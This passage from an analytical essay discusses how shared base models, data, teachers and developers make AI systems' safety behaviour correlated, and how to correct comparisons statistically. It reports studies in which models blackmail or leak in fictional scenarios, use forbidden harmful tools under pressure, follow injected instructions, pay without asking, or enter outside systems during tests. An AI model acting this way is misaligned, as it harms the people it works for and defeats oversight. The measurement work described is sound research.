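In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute that subliminal learning is a reliable way for traits to spread. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did transmit a trait while training all the weights, but only in a small model and with a simpler training method that needed a much higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment). LoRA therefore isn't necessary, but the effect clearly depends on choices that developers rarely publish.

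Whether a student model picks up its teacher's preference also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, and included Qwen's standard system prompt during training. When asked about animals with the same system prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in at most 13.1%, close to the model's 8.9% before this training.

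A quick test may therefore not be enough to rule out inheritance. T could have a trait from R that appears only in conditions like those of its training, and an evaluator who used a different opening instruction would miss it.

These experiments give less evidence about unsafe behaviour than about harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues also reported the transfer of misaligned behaviour, but van der Weijden and colleagues tested only animals, actors and politicians, and Tang and colleagues only animals, trees and colours. One side effect was closer to safety. Qwen normally declined to name a favourite politician in about 20–25% of answers, but it declined less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular politician. Nothing in the filtered numbers gave reason to expect this change.

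### Which origins have researchers isolated?

Controlled experiments, mostly in small models, cover three shared origins: starting weights, training data and teachers. Tang and colleagues varied either the starting weights or the data while holding the other fixed. Their control students also show that the teacher's trait caused the change, rather than fine-tuning in general.

These experiments concern the transfer of a trait, which is only one way for two models to become alike. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) look at errors instead. They trained several kinds of image classifier on the same 2,000 pictures. Two convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other kinds of classifier. This suggests that training on the same data does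 not guarantee the same mistakes, at least in models this simple. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on one set of financial news, the correlations were more widespread, which they attribute to the models' similar architectures. But all eight had already trained on large bodies of text, and overlap between those could have had the same effect.

The effect of a shared base model is harder to isolate in studies of existing systems. Kim and colleagues' increase of 0.076 is for pairs with the same architecture, but many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adaptations of others. Many of these pairs therefore probably share weights too, and the regression can't separate the two effects.

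Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of sharing a developer. A company's models may share data, base models, teachers, safety training and staff, and those released close together also tend to be similar in skill. Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face regression accounts for size, generation, accuracy and architecture, so its increase of 0.066 for models from the same company is the better of their two estimates. Their HELM regression accounts only for accuracy, so its smaller increase could partly reflect release date or size. Both regressions also treat each pair of models as a data point. Each of the 349 Hugging Face models appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs, so the small reported standard errors are probably underestimates.

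Separating the developer's effect from the base model's would take a different design, such as having two teams each adapt the same two base models to produce four systems. If one team's systems took unauthorised actions in the same situations despite having different base models, the team's methods would be the likely cause. If the similarity was instead between systems with the same base model, a competitor's product built on R's base could be a better reference for some purposes than the developer's own next model.

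## What distorts comparisons of safety-relevant behaviour between developers?

The experiment with two teams and two base models would work only if the rate of unauthorised action measured the same thing in all four systems, and in published comparisons it often doesn't. A system can have a low rate because it is not capable enough to take the harmful action, because the model that scores it has similar tendencies, or because the test happens to suit it. Any of these can make the propensities of two developers' systems look more or less similar than they are.

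### Safe, or unable to act?

Suppose a user asks a phone agent, an AI system that operates a smartphone, to download a song, and the next screen requires payment. The safe action is to stop and ask the user, and the unsafe one is to pay. The agent can also tap somewhere irrelevant, which avoids spending money only because the agent did nothing useful.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 moments like this from real phone sessions in more than 130 apps. They gave eight agents the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and classified each agent's next action as safe, unsafe or neither. The table gives percentages for the 684 moments they could score automatically. "Harmless" includes actions classified as safe or neither. "Conditional safety" is the number of safe actions divided by the total number of safe and unsafe ones.

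| Agent | Success on ordinary tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Harmless | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 59.2 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 75.4 | 60.3 |
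| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 71.5 | 37.9 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 90.5 | 66.7 |

AutoGLM is the second most harmless agent, just ahead of Gemini, but it took the safe action at only 19.0% of the moments and did nothing useful at 71.5%. An experiment by Tang and colleagues confirms that an agent can appear safe because it is incapable. When they withheld the screenshots at 200 of the moments, the average rate of unsafe action fell from 13.0% to 4.1% because the agents did nothing useful at 77.0% of them, up from 35.3%.

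Across the eight agents, success on ordinary tasks had a correlation of 0.906 with the share of moments at which an agent took any relevant action, safe or unsafe. More capable agents therefore acted on the decision more often, but this correlation doesn't measure how safely they acted. The correlation between ordinary success and conditional safety was 0.239, and Tang and colleagues conclude from this that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices.

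The low correlation depends heavily on AutoGLM, which is far weaker than the other agents but has the fourth-highest conditional safety. Without it, the figures in the table give correlations of about 0.79 and 0.71, which are hardly different. Even with it, there are only eight agents, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.239 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Claude and MobileAgent are better evidence for the conclusion. They succeed almost equally often at ordinary tasks (although Claude's score comes from a more lenient rule about where a tap may land), but Claude's conditional safety is 88.0%, compared with 31.4% for MobileAgent.

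Conditional safety can also distort comparisons, because it covers only the moments at which an agent acted, and those differ between agents. AutoGLM acted at about 195 of the 684 moments and Seed at about 502. If AutoGLM acted mostly on simpler screens, its score of 66.7% is not comparable with Seed's 80.7%. A fairer comparison would use only the moments at which both agents took a relevant action.

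An evaluator can separate ability from choice by writing the unsafe rate as a product:

unsafe rate = share of moments at which the system acts × share of those at which it chooses the unsafe action.

Suppose R acts at 40% of risky moments and, when it acts, chooses the unsafe action 30% of the time, so its overall unsafe rate is 12%. A competitor's stronger system acts at 90% of risky moments and chooses the unsafe action 20% of the time, for an overall rate of 18%. R looks safer, although it is more likely to choose the unsafe action when it acts. If the laboratory's new model T chooses as badly as R but acts at 90% of risky moments, its unsafe rate will be 27%, more than twice the 12% that the laboratory would estimate from R.

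Two unrelated systems can also look related because both are weak. If R and another system get stuck on the same complicated screens, neither will do harm there, so their unsafe rates will rise and fall together across situations even if their choices have nothing in common. An evaluator who mistook this for a shared propensity would trust R too much, especially as a reference for a target that doesn't get stuck.

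### Capability can raise or lower a safety score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in chat models in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They gave each model a capability score by combining its results on 12 test sets, using the weights that best separated the models. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety score. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

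The correlation with model capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. It was −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer, and −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that records harmful and power-seeking choices. A developer with strong models would therefore tend to look good on the first two tests and bad on the other two, regardless of its safety work.

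Even two parts of one test set can correlate with capability in opposite directions. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about, for example, which of two people committed a crime. The correlation with capability was 0.77 when the text settled the answer and −0.37 when it left the answer open. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability and tests of propensity may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without checking the correlation.

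Later work on agents supports the warning. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024–25 and measured their general knowledge with two standard test sets. Knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios.

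That second correlation was not stable. It was 0.07 among 19 further models and −0.16 among all 40. The difference between the original and pooled figures could be due to chance, because its 95% interval includes zero. Sehwag and colleagues, who used different models and scenarios, report that capability and propensity are largely unconnected.

How an evaluator summarises the results also affects the comparison. In the R-Judge test set, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on the safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with one of the knowledge tests. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test.

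There is no standard correction for capability in safety scores, so an evaluator has to estimate the relation between the two for each test, measure and set of models. Controlling for general knowledge in a regression helps, but knowledge is an imperfect measure of skill with tools, and whatever skill it misses can still look like a difference between developers.

A weak model's good safety score can't always be put down to its weakness. AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks in several steps, counts a failed attempt as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on it. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest for safety, with 0.89 out of 1, and was also among the weakest at graduate-level science questions. But Mistral Nemo did even worse on those questions and scored only 0.35 for safety.

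### Judges that share the target's mistakes

Many evaluations use a judge model in place of an answer key or a human reader. In a simple version, the judge answers every question itself and marks the target system (T) right when their answers match. Suppose T and the judge are both right on 65% of the questions and both wrong on 20%. T alone is right on 5% and the judge alone on 10%, so T's true accuracy is 70%.

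The judge wrongly rejects T's answers on the 5%. It also wrongly accepts any joint error on which both gave the same wrong answer. If m is the share of joint errors that match,

T's score = 65% + m × 20%.

With four options and unrelated mistakes, m is about a third and T scores 71.7%. If T is a close relative of the judge and m is 0.9, T scores 83%. Two equally accurate systems can therefore score more than 11 points apart because one of them is related to the judge. The score is correct only if m is 0.25, because the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers then cancel out.

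A target much stronger than the judge will instead score too low. If T alone is right on 20% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%, the judge rejects T's correct answers on 20% of the questions and can wrongly accept its answers on at most 10%. Even if T and the judge gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong, T's score would be 10 percentage points too low.

Kim and colleagues used as judges the most accurate model from each company on one leaderboard and the most accurate model with each architecture on another. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially their relatives, and underrated more accurate ones. A laboratory that scores its newest model with an older one may therefore underestimate the new model, even though the two are closely related.

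Other judges read a free-text answer and decide whether it is right. Goel and colleagues tested nine such judges on 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. They also asked the models and judges the same questions in multiple-choice form, to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%).

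Across all the models, a judge's scores correlated with similarity to that judge at 0.84 on average. Some of this comes from accuracy, since a strong judge resembles strong models. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was statistically significant for every judge. But these are comparisons of existing models, so similarity could partly reflect something else the judges favour, such as a style of explanation.

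In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) created the relationship between judge and target themselves. They had three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of one base model on each judge's answers. The judges then compared the resulting student models in pairs.

The bias score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with that student's average win rate across both judges. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher than that, so its bias is 20%. The final score is the average of the two judges' biases. The following results are for students built on Mistral 7B, with one judge from OpenAI and one from Google.

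| Who wrote the student's training answers? | Bias (%) |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3 |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9 |
| A model from a later series by the judge's developer | 2.8 |

Sharing a developer had little effect by itself. When the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the bias almost disappeared. Descent from the judge mattered much more, even when the student being tested had been trained by one of the judge's students rather than by the judge itself.

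GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, compared as judges, scored near zero for bias towards their own students, at −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. They could still share a bias, because the score measures only how far the two judges differ. If both rewarded the same style in every student, the score would also be about zero.

The bias doesn't seem to come from judges recognising their students. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small text classifier could identify which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their origin. In a later experiment, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the bias from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite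 answer, such as mathematical ones.

A judge's errors can also depend on a model's generation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to predict models' ability on hard problems from the way they solved easy ones. Judges compared each new model's solutions with those of models from the previous half-year. In early 2025, this worked for three ordinary models, with a mean squared error of 0.24 in mathematics. For the first five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the error was 6.20, and the predictions were all too low. Hiding the working from the judges reduced the error by only about half.

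These experiments concern answers and essays, not unsafe actions. Whether an agent sent a blackmail message is less a matter of taste than whether an essay is good. When Wang and colleagues rescored the blackmail and leak scenarios with a second judge, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.97. For refusals on AgentHarm, agreement between the first and second judges was only 0.69. Judge bias is therefore probably a smaller problem for easily visible acts, as long as the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

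### Two incidents and one contractor

In 2026, Meta and Google each reported that one of its models had entered outside companies' systems during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. A fault in how Irregular set up the tests could have caused both incidents, so they may not reflect a propensity that the models share.

Suppose one set-up in ten leaves the limits of the task unclear. In such a test, any model has a 50% chance of overstepping, and in a sound one it has a 1% chance. (These numbers are invented.) A model's overall chance of overstepping is

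0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%.

If two developers use unrelated set-ups, the chance of an incident with one model stays at 5.9% after an incident with the other. If they use the same set-up, the first incident makes it likely that the set-up is unclear, and the chance of a second rises to about 43%. The second incident would then be weak evidence that the models are alike. This doesn't show that Irregular's set-up was at fault, but the two reports don't rule it out.

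The reports show that each model entered such systems at least once under the conditions of its test. They don't give a rate, which would require the number of comparable tests in which nothing happened. They also don't show that other developers' models are safer, because a developer with nothing to report may have used a different contractor or checked its records less closely. Running both models in another contractor's set-up, and other developers' models in Irregular's, would help separate the models' contribution to the incidents from the contractor's.

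The same test can suit some models better than others, so giving it to every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Tang and colleagues repeated part of their study with a prompt that let agents act without asking whenever the user's instruction already gave permission. With the new prompt, Gemini did nothing useful at 46.5% of the moments, up from 30.0%, and Claude at 51.5%, up from 38.0%. For GPT-5.5, which they added for this comparison, the figure fell from 37.7% to 34.5%. Although every agent received the same new prompt, the change moved GPT-5.5 from clearly worse than Gemini to clearly better.

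A common scoring rule can have a similar effect. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Of the records, 52.7% are unsafe. A model that calls everything unsafe catches them all, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct, so its F1 is

2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than a model would by labelling every record unsafe, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. Ranking developers by this score would therefore place a developer whose models label everything unsafe above some developers whose models are better at telling the two apart.

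### Does behaviour follow the developer?

*PropensityBench*, by Sehwag and colleagues, compares models from several developers under pressure. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error that isn't the agent's fault, while up to 12 increasingly urgent messages push the agent to finish. The messages use one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or a threat to the agent.

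The results allow comparisons between models, but they don't show how often a model would choose the harmful tool if both tools worked, because the safe one never does. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for using harmful tools, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest of the four highlighted models. All four used harmful tools much more under high pressure than under none, though the size of the increase varied.

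Tool names had a large effect on some models. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names, without changing their functions or the warnings, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The models most sensitive to names were o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so in this respect o4-mini was more like a competitor's model than like o3. An evaluator who used o3 as the reference for o4-mini would have missed most of the risk in the scenarios with innocent names.

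Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) introduced the fictional scenarios mentioned above, in which an agent can use blackmail or leaks against the organisation it works for. Wang and colleagues recorded 100 decisions from each model. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. They later extended the comparison to 40 models from 12 developers and added a second behaviour, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

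Among the seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the models' ranking on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on jailbreaks, after adjustment for general knowledge. Some of this apparent effect may be chance, because there were so few models per developer, and the knowledge tests may not have captured differences in the models' skill as agents. Even if the estimate for blackmail and leaks is accurate, about two thirds of the variation was between models from the same developer.

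The comparison of 18 models on three test sets shows how much this depends on the behaviour. The table gives the lowest and highest score for each developer with more than one model. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The injection test measures whether an agent ignores instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads.

| Developer | Models | Resisting injected instructions | Not completing harmful tasks | Recognising safe records as safe |
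|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.31–0.77 | 0.61–0.97 |
| Meta | 3 | 0.31–0.35 | 0.39–0.89 | 0.04–0.28 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0.34–0.81 | 0.24–0.35 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0.60–0.88 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.64–0.94 |

OpenAI's models behave similarly to one another on injected instructions but vary widely on harmful tasks, and so do Meta's. Mistral's and Amazon's models show the reverse pattern. An evaluator who used Llama 3.1 70B as the reference for Llama 3.3 70B would have been nearly right about injected instructions (0.35 and 0.31) but badly wrong about harmful tasks (0.78 and 0.39). The two models did about equally well on the science questions, so a gap in general ability probably doesn't explain the difference on harmful tasks.

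These scores are rough because each model took each test only once and the injection scores leave out invalid outputs, which made up more than 60% of the total for one model in the wider study. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gap between the two Llama models on harmful tasks is much larger.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol on OpenAI's message-board test suggests that a model's generation matters in some cases, but newer models are not reliably safer. Llama 3.3 70B, the later of the two Llama models, completed more of the harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues considered whether generation could explain why the link between knowledge and misbehaviour was weaker in their larger set of models, but concluded that their data couldn't establish this.

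The strongest correlation in their study, 0.72 after adjustment for knowledge, was between two tests of similar behaviour. Models that completed fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm also resisted jailbreaks better. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and judge models from OpenAI scored both tests, although the correlation fell only to 0.67 with a different judge for AgentHarm. The correlation between AgentHarm and avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. To predict whether T will comply with harmful requests, T's own result on another test of compliance may therefore be a better guide than the result of a model from the same developer. Neither test would help much in predicting whether T will blackmail anyone.

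## How much evidence do many related systems provide?

Wang and colleagues ranked 40 models from only 12 developers on blackmail and leaks. If one developer's models tend to behave alike, testing a fifth or sixth of them adds less information than testing a model from a new developer. Counting all 40 as independent cases will make the results look more certain than they are, even if the study measures every model perfectly. A poor reference system causes a different problem, which is that the figures are wrong for some of the systems.

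### Duplicate copies of one original

Anthropologists met this problem in the 1880s. Tylor (1889), in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, catalogued the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and looked for customs that occurred together more often than chance would explain. For example, some peoples name parents after their children. Tylor found this custom alongside husbands living among their wives' families in 22 cases, where he expected 11 by chance, and alongside husbands ceremonially avoiding their wives' relatives in 14 cases, where he expected four. He took such patterns as evidence of causes that act on all of humanity.

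In *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889), Francis Galton questioned whether the peoples were independent cases. According to *Parasites and politics*, he meant that customs from a common source are copies of one original. If the 22 peoples had inherited both customs from three ancestral societies, Tylor would have had three coincidences, not 22. Researchers now call this Galton's problem, and the term covers customs borrowed from neighbours as well as inherited ones.

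Copying can produce absurd findings. In *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, Roberts and Winters (2013) list correlations between acacia trees and tonal languages, and between siestas and the complexity of verbs. They point out that two unrelated traits are much more likely to correlate if both spread geographically than if they change at random.

The term "spurious correlation" comes from a different problem that Karl Pearson described in 1897. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives his example, in which measurements of three bones are grouped in threes at random. The lengths in each group are unrelated, but dividing the first and second by the third gives two ratios with a correlation of nearly 0.5, because a small third bone makes both ratios large. If all three lengths have the same relative variance v, each ratio has a relative variance of about 2v and their covariance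 is about v, so the correlation is about v/2v, or 0.5.

An evaluator could make Pearson's mistake by dividing both unsafe actions and requests for permission by the number of tasks completed. Systems that complete few tasks would then tend to score high on both. Adding more systems would not remove this correlation, because each system's two scores would still share a denominator. In Galton's problem, the systems themselves are related, and adding more does help if the new ones are unrelated to those already in the data.

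### One change, eight models

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein applied Galton's point to species in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). He imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Even if two traits evolve independently, the groups' ancestors will probably differ somewhat in both. A plot of the two traits then shows two separate clusters, and a line fitted to all 40 species suggests that the traits are related, even though they are unrelated within each group.

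A smaller family tree of AI models shows the same thing. Suppose a laboratory derives two base models, A and B, from an earlier one. While building B, it introduces agentic training. For unrelated reasons, it also changes the data in a way that makes B overstep its permissions. Other teams then adapt each base model into four products, which keep the traits of their base model. All four products derived from B have agentic training and overstep their permissions, while those derived from A have neither trait.

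Across the eight products, the correlation between the training and overstepping is 1. If four of the eight had overstepped at random, the chance of a perfect match with the training would be 1 in 70, and the chance of an exact opposite would be the same. The usual test counts both, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten descendants on each side, it would be about 1 in 92,000. But each trait changed only once, on the same branch, so the extra products provide no further evidence that the training causes overstepping.

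### The effective number of systems

The effective number of systems is the number of independent systems that would provide as much information as the related ones. It is easiest to derive for an average, such as the average rate of unauthorised action across all models. Suppose n models fall into groups of m, for instance by developer, and let r be the correlation between two models in the same group. This r describes how alike whole systems are in one measured quantity, whereas ρ compares two systems' peculiarities across situations.

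Give each model's rate a variance of 1. The variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each model adds 1 for itself and r for each of its m − 1 relatives, so the total has a variance of n(1 + (m − 1)r). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(1 + (m − 1)r) / n.

The average of N independent models would have a variance of 1/N. The two are equal when

N = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

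For 30 models, six from each of five developers, with an r of 0.6, the effective number is 30/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 7.5. The average's margin of error is therefore twice what it would be for 30 independent models. The table gives the effective number for other samples with the same r.

| Models tested | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 30 from five developers | 7.5 |
| 60 from five developers | 7.9 |
| 36 from six developers | 9.0 |
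| 10 from ten developers | 10.0 |

The effective number of models can't exceed 5/0.6, or about 8.3, however many the five developers release. So one model from each of ten developers is better evidence about the average than 60 models from five.

The number also depends on the behaviour. If r equals the developer's share of the variation in Wang and colleagues' study and the 12 developers have equal numbers of models, the 40 models count as about 23 independent models for blackmail and leaks, where that share was roughly a third. For jailbreaks, where the share was over half, they count as at most 18. These estimates are rough because the shares come from only seven of the developers, and both would be lower if some developers had more models than others.

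### Why a slope needs a different number

An evaluator who wants to know whether agentic training causes unsafe behaviour needs a regression slope, and 7.5 may be far too low or somewhat too high for that. Relatedness matters for a slope only if relatives resemble each other both in the supposed cause and in the residuals. For equal groups, it multiplies the variance of the slope by

1 + (m − 1) × rₓ × rₑ,

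where rₓ is the correlation between relatives' amounts of training and rₑ the correlation between their residuals. The table gives three possibilities for the 30 models, with rₑ at 0.6.

| How training varies | rₓ | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only between developers | 1 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Without regard to developer | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Only within developers | −0.2 | 0.4 | 75 |

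The last number exceeds 30 because comparing a developer's models with each other cancels out whatever the developer does to all of them. Related systems whose training differs can therefore be better evidence than unrelated ones.

In the first row, even 7.5 is too optimistic. If each developer trains all its models the same way, the regression has only five distinct amounts of training. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 3.2 standard errors in each direction, compared with about 2.0 for 30 independent models. The standard error has also doubled, so the interval should be about three times as wide as the one the evaluator would report.

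### What the corrections assume

The simplest correction is to average the results of the models in each group and analyse the averages. Psychologists have done this by grouping countries into world regions, but *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* argues that this leaves only six to ten data points, too few for a reliable correlation. With five developers, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

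Another option is to choose cases that seem unrelated, as anthropologists did when they assembled the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 cultures. But *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory* cites evidence that ignoring relatedness leads to more false positives and more missed effects even in samples like this.

The other corrections keep all the models. Four invented models, two from each of two developers, show how they differ:

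| Model | Agentic training | Unsafe rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 5 |
| A2 | 2 | 4 |
| B1 | 7 | 15 |
| B2 | 8 | 14 |

An ordinary regression gives a slope of about 1.6 and a correlation of 0.97. But within each developer, the model with more training has the lower unsafe rate.

Clustering the standard errors by developer changes the slope's margin of error but leaves the slope at 1.6. The method allows any pattern of correlation among one developer's models, but assumes that different developers' models are independent. It also needs many developers, usually a few dozen, because it estimates the uncertainty from the differences between groups. With only five, the standard errors tend to be too small. If developer B's models are less safe for some reason other than training, the slope is wrong and clustering does not correct it.

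Developer effects give each developer its own constant, so the regression compares A1 only with A2 and B1 only with B2. The slope becomes −1. Developer effects remove the influence of anything a developer does equally to all its models, known or unknown, but they also prevent the regression from estimating the effect of training that never varies within a developer.

Developer effects can also worsen attenuation. Suppose the true amounts of training have a variance of 5, of which 4 is between developers and 1 within them, and the measurements add an error variance of 0.5. Across all models, the reliability is 5/5.5, or about 0.91. Within developers it is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so measurement error shrinks the estimated slope by a third. A weak effect within developers may therefore be partly due to the correction.

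A mixed model also gives each developer a constant, but treats the constants as draws from a bell curve. It uses comparisons both within and between developers, so its slope here would lie between −1 and 1.6. This makes better use of limited data, but it assumes that the constants are unrelated to the amount of agentic training. If developers who use more agentic training also take less care in other ways, the slope will include some of the effect of taking less care. An evaluator can guard against this by estimating one slope within developers and another between them.

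Felsenstein's solution, independent contrasts, requires a family tree. It replaces n related models with n − 1 differences that should be independent. Here the differences are A2 minus A1, B2 minus B1, and B's average minus A's. In the first two, training rises by 1 and the unsafe rate falls by 1. In the third, both rise, training by 6 and the unsafe rate by 10. Distant relatives have had more time to diverge, so the method divides each difference by the standard deviation the tree predicts. If the predicted variance is 2 for the first two differences and 36 for the third, the correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.24.

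Phylogenetic regression extends this method. It keeps the original data but weights them by the covariance the tree implies for each pair of models. With the same tree and assumptions about change, it gives the same slope as the contrasts.

Felsenstein's method assumes that traits drift in small random steps along every branch, but a developer can change a model's behaviour abruptly. In the earlier tree with eight products, six of the seven differences would be zero for both traits and the seventh would contain both changes, so the correlation between the differences would still be 1. Contrasts therefore don't solve the problem even in its simplest example, unless the evaluator looks at the differences individually and notices that only one is nonzero.

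When the full family tree is unknown, an evaluator can compare pairs of close relatives. *Population Size and the Rate of Language Evolution* recommends such "sister pairs" as a solution to Galton's problem for languages. For AI, each pair might be two products built on the same base model, one with more agentic training. Ten pairs from different base models would count as ten cases. The evaluator needs to know only which models share a base, but the other differences within each pair must be unrelated to the amount of agentic training.

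### A worked case from linguistics

Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, compares three ways of handling related languages on two well-known correlations. In the first, languages that add grammatical elements to the front of words tend to have prepositions, which come before the noun, while languages that add them to the end tend to have postpositions, which come after it. Prepositions are found in 92% of strongly prefixing languages and 21% of strongly suffixing ones. The second correlation is between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds.

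The first method treats every language as independent. The second is a mixed model that estimates one correlation across language families and another within them. The third adds a family tree and estimates whether the two traits tend to change together along its branches. The table gives each estimate with its 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model.

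| Method and level | Affixes and adpositions (422 languages) | Speakers and sounds (1,182 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent languages | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) |
| Mixed model, between families | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) |
| Mixed model, within families | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| Tree model, between families | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.92) | 0.58 (0.34 to 0.78) |
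| Tree model, along branches | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

The correlation between affixes and adpositions appears both between and within language families, although only the tree model has enough information to detect it within families. The correlation between speakers and sounds appears only between families. Jäger concludes that a third factor must explain it, probably geography combined with historical accidents, because a direct cause should also operate within families.

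That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. Population can change much faster than a language's sounds, so today's number of speakers may be a poor measure of the population that shaped those sounds. This error would make up a larger share of the differences between closely related languages and could hide a slow effect within families. *From Text to Thought* cites a link between disease and political conservatism that calls for similar caution. The link lost statistical significance after researchers controlled for language family and region, but that is weaker evidence against an effect than an estimate close to zero with a narrow interval, such as Jäger's.

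Using family groups greatly improved both of Jäger's measures of fit, and using the tree improved them further by a smaller amount. The groups alone provided more than four fifths of the total improvement in one measure, the logarithm of the Bayes factor, in both cases. If AI systems are similar, evaluators could get most of the improvement by recording each model's developer and base model.

Groups leave out how closely their members are related. Jäger notes that grouping languages by family treats Spanish as equally related to Portuguese and to Greek. It also treats the Mongolic family, which is less than a thousand years old, the same as Afro-Asiatic, which is more than ten thousand. Grouping AI systems by developer would likewise treat two versions released a month apart the same as two models released three years apart.

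### When ancestry isn't a tree

A tree gives every model one parent, but developers can merge two models by averaging their weights or train a model on a competitor's outputs. Linguists have the same difficulty with borrowed words, and *Population Size and the Rate of Language Evolution* mentions networks as an alternative to trees.

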